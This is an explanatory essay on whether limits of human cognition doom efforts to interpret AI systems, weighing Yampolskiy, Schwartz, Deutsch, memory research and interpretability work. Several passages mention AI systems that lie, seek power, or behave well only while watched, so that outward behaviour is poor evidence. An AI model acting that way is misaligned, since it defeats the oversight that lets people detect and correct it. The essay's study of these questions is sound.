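# Whether understanding AI systems is doomed to fail: the argument from bounded human cognition

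## The claim and the premises it needs

The argument from bounded human cognition starts from the fact that there are limits to what a human mind can hold, follow and conceive. It concludes that people can never understand advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If the argument is sound, the field of research that tries to explain these systems cannot reach its goal. That would matter to lenders, who need to tell applicants why a system turned them down, to scientists, who would like to learn from systems that predict better than they do, and to developers, who want to know whether a system is deceiving them.

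Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a long list of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers in successive layers to produce an output. The multipliers, called weights, are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and adjusts each weight in the direction that slightly improves the output. After many rounds, the network can translate or play chess.

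Anyone who has the file can read every weight exactly, but this helps less than one might expect. In ordinary software, the code that lets a customer tip a delivery driver exists because a programmer wanted customers to be able to tip. No programmer chose a weight of 0.0173 for a purpose like that. Training produced the value because, together with billions of others, it lowered the error, and the same weight may play a part in both a sentence about France and a sum. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Amodei explains that developers set the conditions for growth, as a gardener supplies water and a trellis, but cannot predict the structure that results. When his team looked at the single units of a language model, they found that a few stood for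 a recognisable concept, while the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated ones.

Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what an AI system computes and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the causal mechanisms inside a trained network. In an early success with image recognition, researchers found a unit that responds to cars and worked out that it does so partly by drawing on units that respond to wheels in the area below. Amodei recalls that the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could do this.

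### Four premises

The people who think the project must fail seldom number their premises, but their case leans on four.

1. *Fixed capacity.* There is a limit to what a human being can hold in mind, work through or conceive.
2. *Excess.* The reasoning of advanced AI systems goes, or will go, beyond that limit.
3. *Every step.* To understand a system one must grasp its reasoning completely, step by step.
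4. *No remedy.* No notation, tool, division of labour, teaching or AI assistance can make up the difference.

Therefore human understanding of advanced AI systems must fail, now or later. Call this the strong claim.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If human capacity had no limit, understanding would only be a matter of time. If there is a limit, it poses no problem for systems that stay beneath it, as some clearly do. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019), the most explicit defence of the strong claim, exempts programs that play tic-tac-toe. Without premise 3, a person who could never follow billions of multiplications might still understand the system at a coarser level of description, as a mechanic understands an engine without tracking its molecules. Without premise 4, the limit could be real and still not matter, because people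 could use aids to get past it, just as a patient schoolchild can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper that hardly anyone could multiply in their head.

Premises 1 and 2 get most of the attention, and the usual evidence, such as the small capacity of short-term memory or the size of the models, bears on them. But the argument also needs premises 3 and 4 to get from a limit to a failure, and these are often assumed in the wording. For example, *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats understanding a powerful system's move as breaking it into a chain of logical steps, each with a complexity K no greater than B, the most a human mind can take in. (K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string.) If the strategy is irreducible, no such chain exists. The paper concludes that as a system's predictions approach the best possible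 accuracy, interpretability "for a fixed observer must strictly decrease".

The demand for a chain of steps is premise 3. The word "fixed" brings in premises 1 and 4, since an observer who may adopt new notation or better instruments is not fixed. Premise 2 is that the strategies of real systems are irreducible, which the paper states only as an "if". Its main example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as pivotal. Their later recognition suggests that they understood at least some of the reason for the move.

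### Falling behind, or bound to fail

A weaker claim, often made in the same words, is that human understanding is currently falling behind AI capability, and that more effort or better tools might change this. Horvitz and West take this position in *A narrowing window to understand AI* (*Science*, June 2026). They warn that the window may close and call for work to keep it open, which would be pointless if the strong claim were true.

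Amodei takes the same side. He described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and said he would bet strongly that interpretability can become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced systems, within five to ten years. He worried that such systems might arrive before then, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew the line between the two positions in a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*. He asked whether AI safety as a whole merely needs more money, more researchers and a little more time, or whether every day brings people closer to a problem they cannot solve. He thinks the second is true, and said that in that case "our actions should be very different". He accepts that written notes, computers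 and narrow AI tools let people do better than they could unaided, but maintains that a significant difference remains. Premise 4 depends on this last claim, which he does not argue for in the interview.

Evidence that models are improving faster than explanations of them would support the weaker claim but not the strong one. The strong claim requires showing that no later improvement could close the gap.

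### "100% accurate" and "completely"

Yampolskiy's argument for this depends on two definitions. Unexplainability is the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". Incomprehensibility is the impossibility of any human "completely understanding" a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. He presents them as complementary, in that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some decisions, and people would not understand some of the explanations it could give.

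His illustration is a lender whose network looks at a hundred facts about each applicant. A report of all hundred, with all the weights, would be exact and useless, because it would just be a copy of the network. A report of the one or two facts that counted most would be clear but inaccurate. The other 98 contributed as well, and on the top two alone the decision might have gone the other way. Yampolskiy generalises: the more accurate the explanation, the less comprehensible, and no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. (He backs this with an argument from data compression, which is a matter for mathematics.)

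If the standard were "99%" instead of "100%", a short explanation could be enough. When two facts settle nearly every application and the other 98 only tip the close calls, an applicant who hears that her debts are too large for her income knows why the bank refused her and what she would have to change. Under Yampolskiy's definition, nobody has explained the decision, but nobody has explained a fever either, because no doctor's account covers what each cell in the body is doing. Yampolskiy comes close to accepting this. He counts human beings as black boxes too, because they cannot say how they recognise a face, and he takes this as support for the view that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. Perhaps it does, but if people also fail the test, failing it cannot show that AI systems are beyond understanding in a way that people are not.

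In the 2021 interview, the host, Lucas Perry, pressed Yampolskiy on whether an explanation that loses some information is still an explanation. Yampolskiy granted that the lost information may not matter between near equals, but replied that as the gap in intelligence widens, a growing share of the decision goes unexplained. This is a better argument than the one from the definitions because it concerns how much an explanation leaves out. However, it is now a prediction about a quantity that somebody could try to measure, rather than an impossibility result.

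The strict standard has some justification when the stakes are very high. Yampolskiy says that a system making a billion decisions a minute will run into its rare failures on the first day, and he does not think "rare" is good enough when humanity could lose everything to one of them. An explanation that is 99% accurate misses the danger entirely if the danger is in the 1% it omits.

### What one wants to understand

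Both definitions concern decisions, but a person may want to understand more than a single decision. The law already requires explanations of single decisions in some areas, such as mortgage lending, where Amodei notes that lenders therefore cannot use models that nobody can see into. Someone else may want to know how the system works in general, across all its inputs, or whether it has one particular property. Amodei hopes that in the long run something like a brain scan could detect faults such as a tendency to lie or to seek power.

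Success or failure at one of these aims implies little about the others. A regulator who wants to know whether an applicant's age affects the lender's network can rerun a batch of old applications with only the ages changed, without fully explaining any decision. A perfect explanation of why the network refused one man may reveal almost nothing about how it will treat the next applicant. Checking for a single property can also be hard. Ruling out deception requires knowing that no situation would trigger it, and the system's outward behaviour is poor evidence because a deceptive system would behave well while people were watching. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. So even if Yampolskiy is right that some decisions of some systems have no explanation that is both exact and comprehensible, it takes a further argument to show that understanding fails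 in general.

### Too long, or out of reach

The limit in premise 1 can also be either a bound of quantity or a bound of kind. Under a bound of quantity, a person could follow any single step of the reasoning but could not get through all ten billion of them. Under a bound of kind, the reasoning depends on a concept that humans are unable to form, so a person could not follow even one step that uses it. Yampolskiy invokes both when he writes that explanations may be "too long to be surveyed" or "too complex to be understood". The difference matters for premise 4 because time, software and a large team all help with length, but adding people does not help if none of them can form the concept.

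The physicist Matthew Schwartz makes the boldest case for a bound of kind. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), he observes that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, or painting to a protozoon, and asks why machines should be able to explain things to us. He is replying to Mario Krenn and colleagues, who hold that a machine that understands something should be able to pass its understanding on to a human. Schwartz thinks the old saying that you have not understood a thing until you can explain it to a child is misleading here, because a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales. Physicists value symmetries largely because symmetries make physics simpler for them. He suggests that machines may have more powerful concepts, which "may never be understandable to human beings".

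Schwartz's evidence is mostly about quantity. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses and a cat's around 10 trillion. PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, had 540 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and such models were growing about tenfold a year, whereas the brains of human ancestors took ten million years to triple in size. He also gives an example from particle physics, where networks trained on simulated data identify top quarks, which are unstable particles, better than methods that draw on physicists' knowledge. Researchers can extract a few simple measurable quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone, and Schwartz expects the difference to grow.

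None of this identifies a concept that physicists cannot form. Ten thousand small corrections, all intelligible but tedious, would leave the same difference. The comparison with a cat assumes the point in dispute. Cats never acquire notation, whereas people who had no calculus built it from things they already had. Schwartz needs to show that this way of making new concepts stops working before it reaches the concepts machines use.

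*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful claim. It defines a xeno-representation as a distinction that a particular model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to concepts of their own. It says that whether a trained model has any is an empirical question. Existing results do not answer that question, because most methods start from a human concept and look for it in the network, so they are bound to find mainly human concepts.

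They also give a mathematical reason to take the possibility seriously. If one treats a network's internal state as continuous, there are uncountably many possible properties but only countably many finite descriptions, so most of the properties have no description. But most of them are also arbitrary sets of states that no network uses. And as Pierucci and colleagues point out, a real network computes with finite precision. With *N* possible states there are 2^*N* properties, which is an enormous but finite number, and each has a description in principle, even if it is too long for anyone to use. For real machines, then, this argument establishes only a bound of quantity.

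Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. If xeno-representations exist, researchers might be able to identify them without interpreting them. They could locate a pattern, show that it recurs, and change the system's behaviour by altering it, all without having a word for what it stands for. That might be enough to detect the pattern and switch it off.

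### Why performance is not enough

Schwartz wrote that he could not wait to read papers by AI that solve problems humanity has long struggled with. Such papers now exist, and in mathematics at least, AI can already perform better than most experts. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a square grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found an infinite family of substantially better ones. In September OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, apparently settling a question that carried a million-dollar prize. Some 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's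 hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

Finding a proof is usually much harder than following one, so a model finding a proof first doesn't show that the reasoning is beyond the experts. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the unit distance proof, shortened it and wrote a commentary. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the result. They could hardly have done this without understanding the argument. The model also used existing tools. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said the advantage of such systems is that they "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. People's lesser stamina limits what they are likely to discover more than what they can follow once it is written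 down.

The Navier–Stokes proof fits premise 2 better. Mathematicians believe it mainly because OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, and that version passed the check. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. But much of the complaint is about the writing. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University objected that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, and he thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Human mathematicians, themselves using AI tools, were also close to a solution when the model found one. Mathematicians had had the proof for only two weeks when NPR reported their difficulties, which is too little time to tell whether the cause is bad exposition or a limit of the human mind.

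A proof is only the model's output, while premise 2 also covers the computation inside the network that produced it. A mathematician could understand every line of the proof about unit distances without learning anything about that computation. Nor does superhuman performance show that a computation is beyond human understanding, because a machine can outperform people by running a simple method very fast. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any human using a method taught in school. Establishing premise 2 would require comparing what a system computes with what people can understand, and so would require some measure of human understanding.

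## How bounded human thought is

Psychologists have no general measure of what a person can understand, but they have measured how much a person can hold in mind at once, which is very little. The best-known figure is seven items, from a 1956 paper by George Miller, who meant it as a rough estimate. Cowan (2001) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that the limit is closer to four. People who remember seven digits are usually repeating some under their breath or joining some into groups, so Cowan collected experiments that made both difficult.

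In an experiment by Cowan's group, adults played a computer game about rhyming words while a voice in their headphones read out lists of digits that they were told to ignore. Occasionally the game vanished and they had to type in the last list. They got about 3.5 digits right, however long the list was, compared with about 5.4 when they listened on purpose. Experiments on vision give similar figures. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel flashed up to twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then showed the squares again and asked whether one had changed colour. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. Cowan put the average adult's capacity at three to five chunks, where a chunk is a group of items associated closely enough to come to mind together. Individuals ranged from about two to six.

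Psychologists disagree about what these experiments measure. Rensink (2001), in *Four-sight in Hindsight*, pointed out that the estimate is four when people must detect a change but only one when they must detect that nothing has changed. He doubted that a central short-term memory explains either number. The dispute hardly matters for premise 1, that there is a limit to what people can hold in mind, because none of the estimates is large.

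Reasoning is different from remembering squares. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring capacity by how many variables a person can relate to one another at once. Suppose a gardener finds that a fertiliser helps tomatoes more in clay than in sand. The effect of one variable depends on another, which statisticians call a two-way interaction. If the difference in benefit between the soils is larger in dry years than in wet ones, the interaction is three-way. If the amount by which drought enlarges that difference depends on the variety of tomato, the interaction is four-way, and many readers will find it hard to follow. Leaving out any of the variables makes the statement wrong, so it is hard to think about in pieces.

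*How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which people interpreted bar graphs of interactions between variables. According to a University of Queensland press release (2005), the subjects were thirty academics, who had to complete written descriptions of what the graphs showed. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction the academics did no better than chance. Halford warned in the release that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure.

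Premise 1 is true in its plainest sense, because a large network combines thousands of numbers at every step and nobody can hold that many in mind. But engineers understand airliners without holding all the parts in mind.

### What grouping and paper do to the limit

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes the training of Steve Faloon, a student of average memory and the paper's third author. For an hour a day, three to five days a week, he listened to random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them. If he succeeded, the next list was a digit longer, and if he failed, it was a digit shorter. His span rose from seven digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice over a year and a half.

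Faloon was a keen runner, and he interpreted the digits as running times. The sequence 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he often turned it into an age. Later he arranged the groups into larger groups. His underlying capacity seems not to have changed. The groups stayed at three or four digits, and when the experimenters switched from digits to consonants, his span dropped back to about six. Cowan lists the study among his evidence for the limit of four.

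The limit applies to the number of chunks, not their size. Cowan notes that chess experts hold bigger chunks in mind than weaker players, but not more of them. He sees no theoretical limit to how large chunks can grow, since a chunk, once formed, takes up one place however much it contains. He also thinks that the limit applies to one level at a time and that people can shift their attention between levels. If a person can attend to four things, and each stands for four others, two levels cover 16 things and ten levels cover about a million.

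Grouping variables hides how they relate to each other. A driver who reads the speed off a dial has one quantity to think about instead of two, but cannot see from the dial how speed depends on distance and time. When every variable depends on all the others, any grouping hides something that matters, which is why Halford used interactions.

Writing things down helps even with a five-way interaction. Five variables with two possible values each give 32 average yields for the gardener's tomatoes. The gardener can find the five-way interaction by subtracting the averages in pairs to get 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs to get 8, and continuing until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. Anyone who can subtract can work out the size of an interaction that thirty academics could not read off a graph, but that person might still have no intuitive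 sense of what it means. The method also takes time, so it is of little use to somebody supervising a machine that acts every second.

People can take in only so much at once, but if a problem breaks into manageable steps or groups, they can work through it by writing things down, grouping them, and taking more time. Studies of human memory cannot show whether the computations of trained networks break down this way, because that depends on the networks.

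### Concepts a mind cannot form

Several philosophers have argued for a limit that writing things down would not overcome. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A rat is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey to things that people can. McGinn thought people are closed to whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection and the brain through the senses, and neither shows them both. He argued that new scientific concepts extend those of perception, as the concept of a molecule extends that of a small object, and that no such extension would ever capture the link between the brain and consciousness. He did not think the link was miraculous, and he thought another kind of mind might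 find it simple.

Jerry Fodor argued for a more general limit, which he called epistemic boundedness, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Any mind has a particular structure that restricts which thoughts it can have, and it would be a strange coincidence if every truth fell within the range of ours. Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turn comes at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky expected humans to face mysteries too because of his work on language. The inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from fragmentary evidence also makes languages of a very different design hard or impossible to learn in the same way. He expected our ability to form scientific theories to likewise put some theories within reach and others out of reach.

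These arguments make it plausible that some truths are beyond people. The strong claim, that understanding advanced AI must fail, is true only if the truths about AI are among them. McGinn's reasoning doesn't apply to AI, except perhaps to the question of whether an AI system is conscious. He could not connect what people learn through introspection with what they learn by observing the brain. A network has no such divide, because a researcher can read both its internal numbers and its behaviour off the same machine. Fodor and Chomsky leave open which truths are out of reach.

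Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, whereas people can ask the questions whose answers are supposedly beyond them. He also used Chomsky's own linguistics against him. Speakers can in principle parse an endless number of sentences, so the books those sentences could make up include the best answers to any question people can ask. But being able to ask a question or parse its answer does not guarantee understanding the answer. Children ask why the sky is blue years before they can follow the explanation, and one can parse every sentence of a book on quantum field theory without understanding the book. Dennett does show that language sets people apart from the animals in these comparisons, so the failures of rats and monkeys are weak evidence about what humans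 can come to understand.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish what a mind can represent from what it can intuitively grasp. Nobody can picture an eleven-dimensional space or a particle that goes through two slits at once, but physicists can represent both in equations, derive predictions and catch one another's mistakes. Vlerick and Boudry think arguments for human mysteries tend to show only that people cannot intuitively grasp something, which does not imply that they cannot represent it.

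If they are right, a concept that a machine uses might always feel strange to people, even if they can work with it competently. Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on what we want the word for. Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, and he was among the best in the world at using and teaching it. An engineer with that kind of command of a neural network could predict what it would do and repair its faults.

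### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can. He models the mind on the computer. Early calculating machines could each do only a few jobs, but above a fairly low threshold of complexity a machine becomes universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can. If minds are programs, an alien or artificial mind could surpass a human one only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology.

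Alan Turing based his theoretical machine of 1936 on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so a person with enough of both could carry out the computation of any neural network. But this assumes unlimited time and memory. Google's PaLM used each of its 540 billion weights about once to produce a word or piece of a word. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 17,000 years to do the same.

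Even someone who lived that long might understand nothing at the end. In a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980, a man in a closed room follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. His replies convince the people outside that he knows Chinese, but he does not understand a word. Philosophers still argue about whether the room as a whole understands Chinese, but what matters here is whether the man does. Running a program does not by itself explain it, even when a person carries out the steps.

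Deutsch has a separate reason for thinking that people can also find the explanations. He argues that saying something is beyond all human explanation is no better than saying it works by magic, since one could say it about anything and learn nothing. This is a good reason not to give up on a question in advance, but it does not guarantee that the answer will be short enough for anyone to use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out what Deutsch's outlook implies about AI. They start from the concepts a machine has and a human interpreter lacks. People could learn some of these through effort, a good translation or a good explanation. The paper uses the term "alien concepts" for those that no human could learn. If a model's important computations depend on many alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability cannot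 succeed.

Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this is not so. The Strong Principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The Weak Principle is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both principles allow people sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and cognitive tools, so they directly contradict premise 4, that no aid can make up the difference.

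Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both principles as conjectures, without arguing for them, and leave it to others to make them precise and to prove or refute them. They say the field depends on whether the principles are true, and that a convincing case against even the Weak Principle should lead researchers to consider working on something else.

They also leave open what an explanatory complexity class is. This matters because, if minds come in several classes, neither principle might apply to an intelligence from a higher class than the human one, and optimists would have to show that real AI systems do not belong to such a class. On Deutsch's view, anything that can explain at all belongs in effect to a single class, but that is the point in dispute.

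Yampolskiy says that people can't completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. The Strong Principle is only about understanding everything important, so both could be true if what people can't follow makes no difference. The Weak Principle is less reassuring, because the part it doesn't cover could include a tendency to deceive that appears once in a million conversations.

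### The gap in intelligence

Yampolskiy's own case for a limit is mainly about intelligence. He observes that selective universities test applicants because some subjects demand more ability than others. Adults simplify explanations for small children until little truth is left, as when they say that a stork brings babies. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger than the gap between an adult and a child, so the machine would have to simplify its explanations for us in the same way. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high, and says that limited memory and attention may make the limit much lower in practice.

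An IQ score cannot measure such a barrier. Modern tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) at 15, and a score ranks someone among people of the same age. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the bell curve that far, about one person in 10²³ would reach it, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Because of how the scale works, we would therefore expect no such scores, whatever people are able to understand. If everyone became far better at reasoning overnight, the test publishers would reset the average to 100, and still nobody would score 250.

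Concepts have no fixed IQ requirement. Testers judge how hard a question is by who gets it right, so if everybody gets it wrong, they can't tell from the results whether it is slightly too hard or impossible. The ability a concept demands also depends on how people teach it. In the 1680s only a handful of people could follow calculus. Human brains have changed little since then, but schools now teach calculus to large numbers of teenagers, using better notation.

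Without the number, only the comparison with children remains. A five-year-old who believes in the stork can learn about DNA at fifteen, so that gap closes. Adults may have no similar growth ahead of them, in which case they could not understand a machine's explanation that required it. That is possible, but Yampolskiy gives no example of a concept beyond every adult. He also accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating one, so people may be able to understand more of a machine's discoveries than they could have made themselves.

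Yampolskiy also argues that no human could fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have many more. This follows only if understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its possible states. A row of a quadrillion light switches has more possible states than a brain with 100 trillion synapses that store five bits each, yet the row is easy to understand. A mind is harder to understand because of how its parts affect one another, which a count of its states does not measure.

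### Distinctions without a human concept

Looking inside machines is a more direct way to find out whether they use concepts that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues call such concepts xeno-representations, and argue that they exist by comparing the number of properties a network's internal state could have with the number of possible descriptions. The comparison does not prove that xeno-representations must exist, although it is easy to mistake for a proof.

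A state is one possible combination of values for a network's activity at one point in its computation, and a property is any set of states. Three units that are either on or off have 8 states and so 2⁸, or 256, properties. Ten such units have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number 309 digits long. If the units can take any value on a continuous scale, there are more properties than finite descriptions. One could in principle list every finite description, starting with the shortest, but by a theorem of Georg Cantor's, no list could include all the properties.

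Real networks have finite precision, so the only difficulty is the length of the descriptions, and most of the properties are arbitrary sets that the network never uses. Pierucci and colleagues count a distinction as a representation only if some structure in the network reliably tracks it and later computation uses that structure. A trained network has finitely many of these, and each can be described finitely, if unhelpfully, by the file of weights plus a note of where to look and what to measure. The distinctions a model uses can therefore all be described, and how many of them people can interpret is an empirical question on which Cantor's theorem has no bearing.

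Pierucci and colleagues give some reasons to expect that people will be unable to interpret some of the representations in AI systems. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so human categories should be prominent in them, but training rewards whatever helps prediction, whether or not people have a concept for it. Evidence on whether separately trained networks converge on shared representations is also relevant. Smell is a suggestive case because people's vocabulary for it is uneven. One network has learned to map odorous molecules by how similar they smell, and the same map predicts how distantly related animal species respond to them. Researchers know what the map represents, even if they have no names for most of the places on it.

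*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from a research fellowship, argues that theoretical concepts are more likely than perceptual ones to become alien. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, whereas physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times and an AI might replace them again. The essay compares this to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and struggles to explain them. The comparison also suggests that people could learn an AI's concepts, since people with the same kind of brain as those in the year 500 did eventually learn electronics.

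To look for xeno-representations, Pierucci and colleagues would start from the network rather than from a human concept. They would take a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, strengthen or suppress it, and check whether the network's behaviour changes in a specific way that random changes of the same size do not produce. If it does, they have located a representation but not yet interpreted it. The representation is a good candidate for a xeno-representation if they can locate it reliably but every attempt to identify the distinction it represents gives a weak or unstable answer.

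They imagine that one pattern in a network is active for a deceptive promise in a dialogue, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late branch that changes the result of a program, and a deceptive cadence in music, where the harmony seems about to come to rest and then goes elsewhere. A person would say these all involve a violated expectation, but the network might be tracking something more exact that this phrase only approximates. The example is hypothetical, as are all the xeno-representations they describe.

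If somebody found a pattern in an AI system that had a clear causal role but that nobody could interpret, the failure would count against the concepts people had tried so far. Pierucci and colleagues accept that such a pattern may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Their method cannot distinguish a concept people have not yet formed from one they are unable to form, so even a confirmed example would not establish cognitive closure. A better test would be to try to teach people the concept, as researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from a stronger program.

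Physicists have sometimes located something well before they could interpret it. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach found that an uneven magnetic field splits a beam of silver atoms in two. They had located the electron's spin, but nobody had the concept yet, and they attributed the result to the electron's orbit. Physicists introduced the concept in 1925. There is still no satisfactory way to picture spin, because nothing is literally turning, but physicists learned to calculate with it and now teach it to students.

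## Understanding a system without following every step

Anybody who knows how to carry when adding can understand the circuit in a computer's processor that adds two numbers, even though it has too many possible inputs to list. Each number is written as 64 binary digits, or bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that listed a billion sums a second would need about 10²² years to finish, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

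The circuit adds binary numbers the way children learn to add ordinary ones. Starting at the right, it takes the two bits in each column and the carry from the previous column. It writes a 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and a 0 otherwise. It carries a 1 to the next column if at least two of them are 1. Three bits have only eight combinations, so a person can check the rule for one column in a minute. Every column follows the same rule, so if each one applies it correctly, the whole sum must be right.

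Someone who knows this can predict the output for any pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever added. She can also explain errors. If some answers are too small by exactly 256, the circuit is probably losing the carry from the eighth column to the ninth, because that carry is worth 2⁸. And she can predict what a change would do. If she cuts all the carry wires, the circuit will output only whether the two bits in each column differ. If she flips every bit of the second number and feeds an extra 1 into the rightmost column, it will subtract.

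She cannot tell from the carry rule how hot the chip gets or how long a sum takes. Many processors work out several carries at once because this is faster, so she may know what a circuit computes without knowing how. She also cannot confirm from the design that the factory made this particular chip correctly. But she understands the circuit better than someone who has memorised a trillion sums with no idea of carrying, even though that person knows far more facts about its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a reading of Aristotle that draws this distinction, in which understanding a thing means grasping its cause as well as knowing it.

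The adder shows that premise 3, which requires grasping every step, is false as a general principle. But neural networks may not be like adders. Engineers built the adder out of identical columns, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such a regular structure.

### Levels of description

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full understanding of any system that processes information requires three levels of description. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the problem and what procedure it follows. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. For the adder, the problem is summing two numbers, the procedure involves carrying ones, and the machinery is transistors. A machine made of cogs could match the chip at the first two levels and be completely different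 at the third.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) apply Marr's scheme to language models. They point out that engineers know the hardware down to its logic gates, wrote the software that multiplies the matrices, and chose the training objective of predicting the next piece of text. Yet engineers still fail to predict many of the resulting abilities. They mainly lack an understanding of the middle level, the procedure that the weights carry out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise say that people know essentially everything about the implementation, and that the useful explanations would be at the levels above it. Even the top level is only partly understood, because knowing that training rewarded good predictions does not reveal which problems the network had to learn to solve to make them.

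What counts as a step therefore depends on the level of description. The same reasoning might be 540 billion multiplications at the level of implementation and, if researchers are lucky, a few dozen operations on meaningful quantities at the level of the algorithm.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, draws related distinctions for scientific software. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. A scientist can have any one of these without the others, and each helps find different faults. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code won't reveal this. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey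 ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed.

Creel thinks definitions of transparency based on tracing steps leave something out. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A network of 20 weights that predicts whether borrowers will repay is simulatable, since anyone can do 20 multiplications, but its intermediate values may not stand for anything a banker would recognise. A points system with 3,000 plainly labelled entries is decomposable, but working out a score by hand would take too long.

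Creel objects that tracing one input to one output shows little about the whole system, because the path might be unusually easy, as when an input immediately produces an error message. No one can trace every path when the inputs are endless, and finding every path would require already knowing how the parts fit together. Even someone who traced every neuron's response to a picture would not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. So following every step is not enough for understanding, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room follows every rule without understanding Chinese.

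### Which steps are relevant

Philosophers of science often discuss these questions in terms that Paul Humphreys introduced. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, the parts that matter for knowing or justifying the result). The process is essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Creel replies that speed is irrelevant, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a programmer can examine the code and the logs afterwards.

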